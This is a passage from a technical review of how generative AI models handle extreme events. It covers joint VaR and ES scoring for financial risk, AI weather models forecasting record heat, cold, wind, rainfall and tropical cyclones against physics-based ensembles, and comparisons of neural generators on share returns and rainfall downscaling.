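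A proper score for ES alone would have to make 10 the best forecast in each situation. The expected score under the coin toss is the average of the two expected scores, so 10 would still be the best forecast. But the correct ES is then 12.5, so no such score can exist. The contradiction disappears if the forecaster must also report VaR, which is 10 in the first situation and 0 in the second.

Asadi and Li (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)*, train and test generative models with a joint score. For losses, with a VaR forecast *v*, an ES forecast *e* and a positive constant *s*, it is

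$$S(v,e;L)=(\mathbf 1\{L>v\}-\alpha)(L-v)+\exp(-e/s)\left[v+\frac{\max(L-v,0)}{\alpha}-e-s\right]$$

The first term is an ordinary score for VaR. The expression in brackets is the same one used for ES in the worst-case bound, and its expected value is smallest when *v* is the true VaR. The best choice of *e* is then the true ES. The score measures excess losses relative to the VaR forecast.

Asadi and Li used this score at the 5% level on two kinds of trading strategy for nine American shares. Their best model, which generated ten-day returns from the previous five days, scored −3.929 on the test data (lower is better), and losses exceeded its VaR 6.6% of the time. A standard econometric model of changing volatility scored −3.774, slightly better than the −3.765 of a generative model that ignored recent returns. But losses exceeded the econometric model's VaR 14.8% of the time, nearly three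 times the intended rate, compared with 1.2% for the model that ignored recent returns. The joint score combines calibration with how well a forecast responds to current conditions, so a model can score fairly well while seriously underestimating how often large losses occur.

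## Do AI weather models work beyond the historical record?

Weather forecasting is an unusually good test of whether generative models work outside their training data, because forecasts can be checked within days and climate warming keeps producing record temperatures. The best AI ensembles now forecast record heat and cold better than the leading physics-based ensemble. However, an AI model failed to forecast the strongest tropical cyclones when its training data contained only weak ones, and the newer studies do not repeat that experiment.

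Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture, which still apply in weather that nobody has observed. AI weather models instead learn from past data how the atmosphere changes over 6 or 12 hours. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They are usually compared with two of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts: HRES, a single high-resolution forecast, and the 50-member IFS ensemble.

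### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model can learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. They used FourCastNet, a deterministic model, meaning that it gives one forecast for each starting state. From ERA5 data for 1979–2015, they made five training sets:

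- **Full:** all the data.
- **No strong cyclones:** no snapshot with a sea-level pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centre, and this limit excludes roughly Categories 3 to 5. It removes a quarter of the data.
- **Random removal:** the same amount of data as in the previous set, but with all the strong cyclones kept.
- **No strong cyclones in the Western Pacific.**
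- **No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.**

They trained five networks on each set, starting from different random weights, for 25 networks in total. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018–2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each network made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions, for a total of 5,100 forecasts per training set.

The models trained on full or randomly reduced data forecast the storms' intensification fairly well, though their storms were somewhat too weak. The models trained without strong cyclones had some skill for about a day if the forecast began while the storm was still weak. Once the real storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the forecast storm almost stopped intensifying. If the forecast began after that point, the models predicted that the storm would weaken. None of these forecasts reached the lowest observed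 pressures. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable and about to break down.

Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows how misleading such forecasts can be. Its winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all 255 forecasts from the models trained on the full data reached Category 5, about a day late. All 255 forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones began with a weakening storm and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for five days. Varying the starting conditions and network weights is a common way to estimate uncertainty, but every variation of these models greatly underestimated the storm.

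Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. The models trained without strong cyclones matched the others on average global and tropical weather, on Category 1 and 2 storms, and on the paths of the strongest storms. As in the earlier likelihood and CRPS examples, the models scored well on average despite missing the tail of the distribution.

A tempting explanation is that the models had not learned the physics of cyclones. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the pressure force towards a cyclone's centre roughly balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

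$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

Here *Z* is the height of a surface of constant pressure, *r* is the distance from the centre, *V* is the wind speed, *g* is gravity and *f* is the strength of the Coriolis effect. Forecasts from the models trained on the full data and from those trained without strong cyclones violated this balance to a similar degree within about 200 km of the centre. The lack of balance therefore doesn't explain why only the models trained without strong cyclones failed, and enforcing balance in training might not help.

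### What transfers from one region to another

Even without strong tropical cyclones, the training data contained many winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the model predict strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones get their energy from condensing water vapour, while storms at higher latitudes get it from temperature contrasts. Winds in tropical cyclones strengthen as the pressure falls, but at higher latitudes low pressure often occurs with light winds. Training on equally low pressures is therefore not enough if the storms that produced them behave differently.

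Training on strong tropical cyclones from one ocean did help the models forecast them in another. The models trained without strong Western Pacific storms forecast intensification for all 13 Category 5 storms in that basin, and many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13, they did about as well as the models trained on the full data. The models trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did much better on Atlantic storms than those trained without any strong cyclones. This result was not guaranteed, because the inputs implicitly reveal the location and a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

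Real forecasts are further evidence of this transfer. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which was about twice the maximum in the region's training data. Two AI models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. A follow-up study by Sun and others attributes the successful forecasts to similar events elsewhere in the training data and calls the effect "translocation".

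The removal experiment covers only one early model and one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it needed relatively little compute to train, yet each network took about a week on four GPUs. They expect newer models, including probabilistic ones, to have the same limitation because those models learn in much the same way, but they did not test this. The gap in the training data was also large. A model in actual use has trained on many Category 5 storms, so it would usually extrapolate less far.

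### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) kept the training data unchanged and looked for real weather outside its range. For each grid point and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 for 1979–2017. In 2020, weather over land outside Antarctica broke the heat records 162,751 times, the cold records 32,991 times and the wind records 53,345 times. In a stable climate, heat and cold records would be about equally common, so the ratio of about five to one reflects a distribution shift. The number of independent events is much smaller, since one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

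Three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly had smaller errors than HRES on all the weather of 2020. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times (the time between the forecast and the weather it predicts), and the gap was largest at short lead times. The results for 2018 were similar.

The AI models also predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke a record, as if the forecasts had a soft upper limit near the old record. HRES's error was nearly constant for cold records, and it had only a mild tendency to underestimate larger heat and wind records.

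To check for the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better. This check avoids selecting cases by outcome, but it uses far fewer cases and leaves out every record that either model failed to forecast.

### A forecast of the average is never as extreme as the weather

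The main objection to this comparison is that the two kinds of forecast represent different things. Deterministic AI models are usually trained to minimise squared error, so their ideal forecast is the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible outcome. If tomorrow's temperature could be anywhere from 36 to 42 °C, the ideal average forecast is around 39 °C, which will be too low if the temperature reaches a record 41 °C.

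An ideal forecast of the mean would also produce error that grows in a straight line, as in the earlier example of a signal plus noise. Because growing error can come from either such a forecast or a model that cannot extrapolate, Van Velthoven and colleagues reject it as proof of a structural limit.

The physics-based system shows the same effect. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES forecast a higher temperature than the IFS ensemble average in more than 80% of the heat records in 2022. HRES therefore had a much smaller error on records than the ensemble average, although both use the same physics.

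Biegert and colleagues removed the difference in aims by converting each deterministic forecast into a probability distribution. Their method fits the relation between forecasts and outcomes, assuming only that a higher forecast should shift the distribution toward higher values. When they scored the monthly records of 2020 with the threshold-weighted CRPS, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. They fitted the distributions to the same outcomes they scored, so the scores measure how much information the forecasts contain, not how well a user would have done with them at the time.

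The objection explains less of the gap at short lead times. Forecasts a day ahead have less uncertainty to average over than forecasts a week ahead, yet Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap at short lead times. Biegert and colleagues also summarise a parallel test on records from 2022, in which HRES remained the best model at short lead times even after the conversion, though not consistently at longer ones. Some of the deterministic models' deficit may therefore be real.

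Averaging clearly matters at longer lead times. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) examined six deterministic AI models 10 to 15 days ahead. The AI models beat physics-based models on several standard measures but generally caught less of the extreme heat than ECMWF's model, largely because their forecasts were too smooth.

### Probabilistic models on the records of 2022

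Probabilistic models avoid the problem because they generate many possible outcomes instead of an average. Zhang and colleagues still expected these models to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather, since they learn from the same historical data. Two studies from October 2026 tested this on the weather of 2022.

Wessel and colleagues compared Google DeepMind's GenCast and FGN with the IFS ensemble at forecasting heat over land up to five days ahead. They defined records relative to 1979–2017 and scored all cases, including those where no record fell. Three days ahead, FGN's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than that of the IFS ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% better. A standard statistical correction improved the IFS ensemble's score by 14%.

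Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on the lead time, exceeded every member of the IFS ensemble. The share was 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast. Correcting the IFS ensemble reduced its share to 9–16%, as low as for the AI models. Most of the uncorrected ensemble's misses therefore occurred because it was too narrow or too cool, which a simple correction can fix, so they are weak evidence of which approach extrapolates better.

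Van Velthoven and colleagues covered cold and wind as well as heat, two to ten days ahead. They defined records relative to 1979–2021 and used a coarser, 1.5-degree grid. Their four AI ensembles were FGN, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. At two days, the AI ensembles improved the threshold-weighted CRPS by 18–34% for record heat and by 34–41% for record cold. At ten days, the improvements were 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

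The study also set thresholds beyond the old record, measuring the distance in standard deviations of each month's yearly extremes. For heat two standard deviations beyond the record, the advantage at two days grew to 55–62%. Only 28 observations were that extreme, and some of them probably came from the same heatwave, so this is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it looks. Much of the gain came from avoiding false alarms. The forecast probability of such heat was 8.3 times its observed frequency in the IFS ensemble and about two thirds of it in FGN.

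On the 28 observations alone, FGN's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the IFS ensemble's. Because of the forecaster's dilemma, this does not show that the physics-based ensemble is better, and it means the heat results provide little direct evidence about the most extreme events.

The evidence for cold is more convincing because the AI forecasts were better when the extreme weather happened. All four AI ensembles reduced the part of the score that came from the 203 observations at least two units beyond the old record. FGN's average penalty on these observations was 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for the IFS ensemble.

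Wind was harder to forecast. Three of the AI ensembles scored 16–19% better than the IFS ensemble on record wind at two days, but GenCast-mini scored 29% worse. At ten days and two units beyond the record, U-Cast and FGN were also about 5% worse than the IFS ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen still did better. FGN gave these winds 5.3 times as much probability as their frequency justified. This is the opposite of the soft upper limit that Zhang and colleagues described, so a probabilistic model can also fail beyond the record by overestimating how likely extreme winds are.

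### Rankings depend on the reference data

Nobody has an exact map of past weather, so these studies compare forecasts with one of two estimates, ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis. The operational analysis is the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts. It has a finer resolution than ERA5 and shows more detail in mountains and along coasts.

In their main test, Zhang and colleagues evaluated the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against the operational analysis. In a further test, they evaluated HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather all against the operational analysis, and HRES still performed better. But the old records came from ERA5 in both tests. Switching the 2020 data to the operational analysis raised the number of wind records from 53,345 to 338,235. The weather was the same, so the extra records come from differences between the datasets.

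Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison on their coarser grid. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when measured against the operational analysis. For heat, the ranking reversed in the same way even among records that both HRES and an AI model had correctly forecast. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both references, but where both HRES and an AI model had forecast a wind record, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5. The evidence that deterministic AI models do worse than HRES on records is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature, though even the wind result depends on which cases are selected.

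The probabilistic results also depend on which dataset is used as the reference. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. GenCast and FGN, whose operational versions were fine-tuned on the analysis, clearly beat the IFS ensemble when the analysis was the reference. With ERA5 as the reference, the results were mixed, and the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the reverse pattern in 2020.

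Weather stations provide a more neutral test, because each station's own history can define its records. At 5,778 stations, FGN improved the Brier score for record heat by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead, when it was daytime over most land. GenCast's improvements were 7% and 16%. The AI models' advantage for record heat therefore seems real, but smaller than the comparison with the operational analysis suggests. About half of the station records still exceeded every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS ensemble.

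### Better cyclone tracks, but winds that are too weak

Grid-point records of temperature and wind provide little information about tropical cyclones, where Sun and colleagues found the failure. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested probabilistic models on 178 cyclones with hurricane-strength winds, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025, in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* Each 15-day forecast had about 50 members and started around 12 hours before the cyclone's first recorded wind measurement.

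The evaluation scored the tracks by turning the members' storm positions into a smooth probability map and measuring the map's density at the storm's real position. In 2025, FGN did better than the IFS ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms with enough detected tracks, and GenCast did better on 78%. Among 106 earlier storms, GenCast beat the IFS ensemble on 68%, and FourCastNet 3, a probabilistic successor to FourCastNet, beat it on 58%. In 2025, the AI models were also better at locating the strongest winds and lowest pressures.

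FGN and GenCast underestimated peak cyclone winds at short and medium lead times, while the bias of the IFS ensemble stayed below 10%. The AI models may have learned this error from ERA5, in which cyclones are too weak, rather than failed to extrapolate. Their storms were similar in intensity to ERA5's even after further training on the operational analysis. If so, training on more data with the same bias would not correct the error.

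The models learned the relationship between a storm's peak wind and its lowest pressure. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the operational analysis. Reproducing this correlation is a weaker requirement than satisfying the balance of forces that FourCastNet violated, because it concerns only one wind speed and one pressure at a time.

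All the cyclones in this test were real, and track scores counted only the ensemble members in which the storm appeared. The results therefore don't show how often the models forecast cyclones that never form, which matters for estimating the probability of a cyclone. The study also didn't remove strong storms from the training data, so the models could learn from decades of earlier ones.

### Diffusion models and CRPS-trained ensembles

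No one way of training a probabilistic model was consistently better across these tests. FGN, which trains on the CRPS, was slightly better than GenCast, a diffusion model, on record heat in 2022 and forecast better tracks for 61% of the 2025 cyclones. But GenCast forecast better tracks than FourCastNet 3, which also trains on the CRPS, for 62% of the earlier storms. GenCast also had a lower CRPS around those storms, although it underestimated their peak winds more than FourCastNet 3 did.

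Van Velthoven and colleagues' results vary as much within each type as between types. The table gives the improvement in threshold-weighted CRPS over the IFS ensemble for forecasts two days ahead, with ERA5 as the reference. Negative values mean the AI model was worse.

| Model | Training method | Record cold | Cold two units beyond the record | Record wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchesWeatherGen | Flow matching | 40.6% | 20.0% | 18.9% |
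| GenCast-mini | Diffusion | 35.2% | 29.5% | −29.1% |
| U-Cast | CRPS | 38.3% | 29.1% | 16.1% |
| FGN | CRPS | 33.7% | 41.5% | 15.7% |

The models also differ in size, resolution, training period and starting data, so we cannot isolate the effect of the training method from this table. For example, FGN had the most recent training data, and GenCast-mini is a lightweight version of a larger model.

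The correlation between wind and pressure gives no sign that CRPS training makes FGN worse on joint extremes, even though the training score treats each variable and location separately. FGN applies the same few random numbers to the whole globe, which forces each ensemble member to vary in a coordinated way.

### Local records can be familiar weather

A record in these studies may not be new to the model. All of the studies define records separately for each calendar month, so a January heat record may be cooler than an ordinary April day in the same place. Temperatures that are unprecedented at one grid point may be common a few hundred kilometres away. A global model can learn from those other months and places, as the cyclone and Dubai results suggest. Biegert and colleagues also tested records for the whole year, which have no precedent in any month at the same location but may still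 have precedents elsewhere.

Wessel and colleagues defined records using data up to 2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of FGN that made the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021. Some of the 2022 "records" may therefore have been less extreme than weather in FGN's training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this problem by defining records using data through 2021.

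The studies thus address different questions. The 2022 results count against a general claim that AI models forecast record weather worse than physics-based ones, at least for heat and cold. Sun and colleagues tested whether a model can forecast an event stronger than any of its kind in the training data, anywhere in the world, and found that FourCastNet could not do so for cyclones. The objections to the comparison with HRES do not apply to their result. The successful and unsuccessful models had the same architecture, training objective and reference data, so neither averaging nor a mismatch between datasets can explain the difference. Wessel and colleagues accept that their own results do not rule out limits to extrapolation, and they recommend removal experiments to find them.

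Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 journal articles and concluded that physics-based models still lead on record-breaking events. Almost all the tests they found on such events used deterministic models, and the review left out preprints, including the October 2026 studies. Still, AI models repeatedly had trouble predicting severity in the review's case studies. During the record rainfall in Henan, China, in July 2021, GraphCast located the rain better than HRES but underestimated the total. When a cold front crossed the American High Plains in December 2022, AI models predicted its arrival better than operational physics-based models three to four days ahead, but not its extremely sharp drop in temperature.

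### Generating storms stronger than the training data

In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller removal test on a probabilistic model, a rainfall generator called StormGen. They trained this diffusion model on hourly rainfall in southeast Texas but withheld the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. The model then generated 32 versions of each withheld storm from its first hours of rain.

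For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity. This share did not systematically fall for more severe storms. A diffusion model can therefore generate rainfall beyond the combinations of duration and peak intensity in its training data. But the researchers instructed the model to produce an extreme storm, so the test doesn't show whether it would generate such storms with the right probability.

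For Harvey, the model generated 64 continuations from a single hour of rain. In the median continuation, two watersheds in Houston received 268 mm over the next 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. One in ten continuations exceeded about 460 mm. The real amount was within the generated range, but a plug-in estimate of flood risk from these samples would probably be too high. Tsao and colleagues advise calibrating the storms before using them to estimate exceedance probabilities.

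### From forecasting an event to estimating its frequency

A model that forecasts weather well may not estimate long-run risk well. A forecast starts from the observed atmosphere, which may already contain the conditions for a heatwave or a growing storm. To estimate how often a city will face a Category 5 cyclone, a model has to generate such storms by itself and at the right rate.

Climate emulators are AI models that generate many years of artificial weather, and they could help estimate the risk of very rare weather with little computing power. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) combined very large ensembles from an emulator with extreme value statistics to estimate very rare rainfall and temperatures, and reports well-constrained uncertainty. However, an emulator trained on one period may not generalise to conditions absent from that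 period, according to the paper.

If an emulator behaves like the FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones in the removal experiment, its storms will stop intensifying near the strength of the strongest ones in its training data. Running it for longer would reduce the sampling error but would not remove this limit. Sun and colleagues therefore doubt that current emulators can reliably estimate return periods for events beyond their training data, although they stress that this may vary by type of event.

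## Which model families hold up better?

In direct comparisons, no family of generative models has estimated the tail best on every kind of data. When the distribution hasn't changed, tail estimates differ a great deal between families, but also between versions of the same family and between training runs of the same model. When the distribution shifts, most models err in the same direction regardless of family, because they learned from the same outdated data.

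### Simulated share returns

Engel and colleagues compared five neural generators with two simple baselines and their own method. They trained each on 10,000 simulated days of returns for 100 shares. They then compared the generated returns with the same distribution that produced the training data, so the test involved no distribution shift.

The neural generators were flow matching, a diffusion model with 1,000 steps, a Wasserstein GAN, a continuous normalizing flow and OT-Flow. The Wasserstein GAN trains its generator to reduce an estimate of the Wasserstein distance to the data. The last two models follow a differential equation from noise to data. The continuous normalizing flow trains by maximum likelihood, and OT-Flow adds a penalty that favours straight paths. The simple baselines were a normal distribution with the means and covariances of the training data, and the bootstrap, which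 draws training days at random with replacement.

The new method, semi-discrete optimal transport, has no neural network. It works in three steps:

1. Divide a cube of uniform noise into cells, one for each training observation. A noise point *x* belongs to the observation *yᵢ* with the largest value of ⟨*x*, *yᵢ*⟩ + *hᵢ*, where *hᵢ* is an adjustable number.
2. Adjust the numbers *hᵢ* until all *N* cells have the same volume, so that each observation has a probability of 1/*N*.
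3. To generate a sample, draw a random point in the cube, find the nearest cells and output a weighted average of two neighbouring observations. The method skips pairs of cells between which the output would change too abruptly.

The output can jump from an ordinary day to a crash between one cell and the next, so the Lipschitz limit on neural generators does not apply. A crash that happened once in 10,000 days also keeps roughly that frequency in the generated data. But every sample lies on or between observed days, so a portfolio with fixed weights can never lose more in the generated data than it would have lost on its worst training day.

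The table gives tail ratios, the frequency of extremes in generated data divided by their frequency in real data. A ratio below 1 means the model generates too few extremes. Each figure is the average over five training runs ± the standard deviation between runs. "Mild" and "severe" are the least and most heavy-tailed of four simulated markets. The thresholds are three and four standard deviations from zero.

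| Method | Mild, beyond 3 | Mild, beyond 4 | Severe, beyond 3 | Severe, beyond 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 1.12 ± 0.03 | 1.08 ± 0.03 | 4.9 ± 1.9 | 2.8 ± 0.8 |
| Continuous flow | 0.96 ± 1.06 | 0.70 ± 1.00 | 311 ± 34 | 201 ± 49 |
| OT-Flow | 0.64 ± 0.21 | 0.28 ± 0.18 | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 0.10 ± 0.04 |
| Diffusion | 1.32 ± 0.09 | 1.04 ± 0.07 | 49 ± 10 | 35 ± 8 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 1.19 ± 1.28 | 0.44 ± 0.58 | 10.9 ± 2.4 | 6.8 ± 2.0 |
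| Normal distribution | 0.16 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 3.4 ± 0.4 | 0.29 ± 0.06 |
| Bootstrap | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| Semi-discrete transport | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.85 ± 0.01 | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 0.89 ± 0.02 |

In the mild market, whose tails are about as heavy as those of real S&P 500 shares, flow matching was the most dependable neural generator. Its score was close to 1 at both three and four standard deviations in every run. The continuous flow had a better average at three standard deviations, but its runs varied too much for the average to be a good guide to any single run. The diffusion model was slightly better than flow matching at four standard deviations and clearly worse at three. In the next market, flow matching scored 1.01 and 1.02, closer to 1 than the new method's 0.94 and 0.93.

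All the neural generators became distorted or unstable in the severe market. The continuous flow failed completely, with a tail ratio of 311. The true distribution puts about 1 return in 600 beyond three standard deviations, so about half of the flow's returns were that extreme. Its energy distance was also very poor, so an ordinary test would have caught the problem. The diffusion model is more worrying because it had a better energy distance than the normal distribution but generated 49 times as many extreme returns as it should have.

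In the severe market, a ratio above 1 at three standard deviations doesn't necessarily indicate a heavy tail. A few enormous jumps account for nearly all of the standard deviation, so even a normal distribution exceeds three standard deviations more often than these returns do. OT-Flow and the normal distribution both generated far too few returns beyond four standard deviations.

Engel and colleagues attribute the deterioration to the steeper maps that neural generators must learn in severe markets. But they made the markets more severe by making jumps rarer as well as larger, so the generators also had far fewer jumps to learn from. Each share jumped on about 315 of the 10,000 training days in the mild market but on only about 18 in the severe one. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of steeper maps from the effect of having less data on jumps.

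The tail ratio measures how well a model reproduces the frequency of past extremes. The bootstrap scores perfectly by construction because it resamples past data, but it cannot generate a new combination of returns. The new method's ratios are slightly too low, probably because averaging an extreme day with a milder one produces a less extreme day.

### Training on old markets and testing on new ones

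Engel and colleagues also trained the same methods on real S&P 500 returns from 1962–2004 and tested them on returns from 2005–2026, which cover the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 crash. They picked 100 shares for each of five runs, all from the index as it stood at the end of the training period. The errors below are for the 1% ES, averaged over 100 random portfolios.

| Method | Tail ratio beyond 3 standard deviations | Error in 1% ES |
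|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 1.23 ± 0.60 | 38% ± 21 |
| Continuous flow | 7.9 ± 7.5 | 46% ± 19 |
| Bootstrap | 0.38 ± 0.03 | 51% ± 3 |
| Semi-discrete transport | 0.33 ± 0.03 | 51% ± 3 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 0.66 ± 0.25 | 55% ± 20 |
| Flow matching | 0.30 ± 0.08 | 58% ± 7 |
| Normal distribution | 0.21 ± 0.16 | 71% ± 2 |
| OT-Flow | 0.21 ± 0.17 | 82% ± 2 |

The bootstrap reproduces the training data, so it has practically no fitting error, yet its ES was wrong by half because the test period differed from the training period. Returns beyond three standard deviations were about 2.6 times as common in the test period as in the bootstrap's samples. A generative model that learned the old distribution perfectly would have made the same error. The new method did no better than the bootstrap, and flow matching, the most dependable neural generator on mild simulated data, did slightly worse.

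A poor fit can still add to the error, as the results for OT-Flow and the normal distribution suggest. The diffusion model had the lowest average error, but it had already generated too many extremes in the simulated markets, which would have partly offset the lack of extremes in the old data. The standard deviation between runs was 21 percentage points, so it would be unwise to conclude that diffusion models cope better with market shifts.

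Some of the apparent shift may come from how Engel and colleagues prepared the data. They set a share's return to zero on every day it was not in the index. Many shares in the index in 2004 joined long after 1962, so the training data could contain many artificial zeros, which would make extremes look rarer than they were. The bootstrap copies these zeros, so its error measures the difference between the two datasets, which may be larger than the change in the market.

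In a trading test over the same later period, every generator was retrained each year and its samples were used to choose a portfolio with balanced long and short positions. Semi-discrete transport achieved the best ratio of return to volatility, at 0.70, followed by the continuous flow at 0.40. With the bootstrap's samples, the optimised portfolio held no shares at all. These results are weak evidence about risk estimates, because profits also depend on predicting average returns. The semi-discrete transport portfolio earned less than 1% a year, and the continuous flow had some of the least reliable tails in the other tests.

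The ranking of the neural generators may not apply to larger or better-adapted models. The networks had three hidden layers of at most 512 units, and all started from Gaussian noise. They generated each day separately, so unlike a bank's usual model, they could not respond to a recent rise in volatility. Engel and colleagues were also evaluating their own method, and all three work for Simudyne, a company that sells simulation software.

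### Other comparisons on financial data

A comparison over a much shorter period also found that resampling is hard to beat. In *Diachronic Sample Integration*, Zhao, Wong and colleagues (2026) trained generators on prices of five heavily traded American securities from November 2019 and tested them on the first week of December. They used 1,000 generated examples, each covering 15 minutes of trading, to measure the average error in VaR and ES at the 5% level for 65 trading strategies.

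On the real prices, the average error was 30% for a Wasserstein GAN, 22% for a diffusion model and 12% for Tail-GAN, a GAN that trains on a joint score for VaR and ES. Using past profits and losses directly, without a generative model, gave an error of 11%. On simulated prices, where the distribution did not change, the errors were 17%, 8%, 5% and 3% respectively. Drawing 1,000 examples from the true distribution also gave an error of 3%, so past data were nearly as good as samples from the true distribution as long as the distribution stayed the same.

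The ranking of families can also depend on how people use the models. The diffusion model's error on real prices fell to 11%, slightly below Tail-GAN's, when Zhao and colleagues pooled samples from 20 stages of its training instead of using one final version. The same procedure barely helped either GAN, because the Wasserstein GAN's versions mostly erred in the same direction and Tail-GAN's versions were too similar to each other.

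There is less evidence on VAEs. *Synthetic Financial Data Generation for Enhanced Financial Modelling* (2025) compared a VAE with TimeGAN, a GAN for time series, and with ARIMA–GARCH, a standard statistical model of returns with changing volatility. The VAE was the most stable to train, but its tails were too light. *Deep Generative Models for Synthetic Financial Data* (2025) compared the same three kinds of model on S&P 500 returns. In plots against the real series, TimeGAN reproduced the extreme events and the clusters of volatile days, while the VAE's returns were smoother. Such plots can show that a tail is much too light, but they can't show whether a 1% ES is accurate.

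These results are consistent with the theory that VAEs generate light tails, but they are too few to show how a well-designed VAE would perform. None of these comparisons included an autoregressive neural network. ARIMA–GARCH also predicts each return from earlier ones, but it has only a few parameters, so its results provide little evidence about large networks.

### Rainfall in an unfamiliar region

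Climate researchers have also compared model families on downscaling, which turns a coarse weather map into a detailed one. Flood planners need the detail because a coarse map averages out the heaviest local rain. Many detailed maps can match the same coarse map, so a generative model can produce several plausible versions.

Singh, Papalexiou and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive inter-comparison of generative AI models for super-resolution precipitation downscaling*, compared a Wasserstein GAN, a diffusion model and a U-Net, which is an image-processing network that gives a single prediction. They trained the models on daily rainfall in the Central Plains and Northwest of the United States and tested them on 12,348 days in the Northeast. The models had to recover rainfall on a grid of about 9 km from data on grids of about 72 or 144 km.

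All three models reproduced ordinary rainfall well in the new region. They differed on the rarest, wettest days, mostly above 150 mm, and the differences were larger when the input was coarser. The U-Net generated too little extreme rain, as expected of a model trained to predict the average. The GAN was generally closest to the true frequency of extremes. The diffusion model varied most between training runs, and some runs produced much heavier rain than any in the real data.

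This last result may come from the data transformation rather than from diffusion models themselves. Singh and colleagues trained only the diffusion model on the logarithm of rainfall, and the other two on rainfall itself. Converting back from logarithms turns a small error at the top of the scale into a large one. A fair comparison of the families would use the same transformation for all three.

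The test was also easier than estimating flood risk from scratch. Each coarse map already contained the average rainfall over every large square, so the models only had to distribute it within each square. The region was new to the models, but all the data came from 1980–2014, so Singh and colleagues did not test them under a future climate.

They trained each model ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that set a network's initial weights and other random choices in training. The most useful finding for risk estimation is that the frequency of extreme rain differed more between these ten versions than between repeated samples from one version. An analyst who trains a single model and draws many samples from it will therefore underestimate the uncertainty in the tail. Spatial patterns varied much less between seeds, so realistic-looking maps do not mean that the estimated frequency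 of extremes is stable.

Using fewer diffusion steps to save computing time can also affect the tail. The GAN generated the whole test set in 1.3 seconds, while the diffusion model took 98 minutes with 500 steps. Cutting the steps to 100 reduced this to 21 minutes with little loss of quality. With 50 steps, the spatial patterns remained similar, but the extremes became less stable and several versions generated far too much heavy rain. Someone who chose the number of steps by looking at typical maps could miss this problem.

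### Heat and rainfall in a warmer climate

Researchers can test downscaling models under a changed climate by using physics-based simulations of the future. In *An intercomparison of generative machine learning methods for downscaling precipitation*, Rampal, Ward-Leikis and colleagues (2025) trained eight models on one simulation of New Zealand's climate from 1960 to 2096. They then tested the models on four simulations driven by other global climate models, which warm at different rates. Most of the eight downscaling models had closely related network designs.

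The table gives the average error in rainfall on the wettest day of the year late this century, and the bias in the projected change in that rainfall. A negative bias means the model underestimated how much extreme rain would increase. "Correction" means the generative model adjusts a U-Net's prediction instead of generating the whole map.

| Model | Error, wettest day (mm) | Bias in projected change (percentage points) |
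|---|---|---|
| U-Net alone | 25.5 | −6.0 |
| GAN, first version (correction) | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| GAN, second version (correction) | 9.3 | −6.9 |
| Diffusion | 12.9 | −5.3 |
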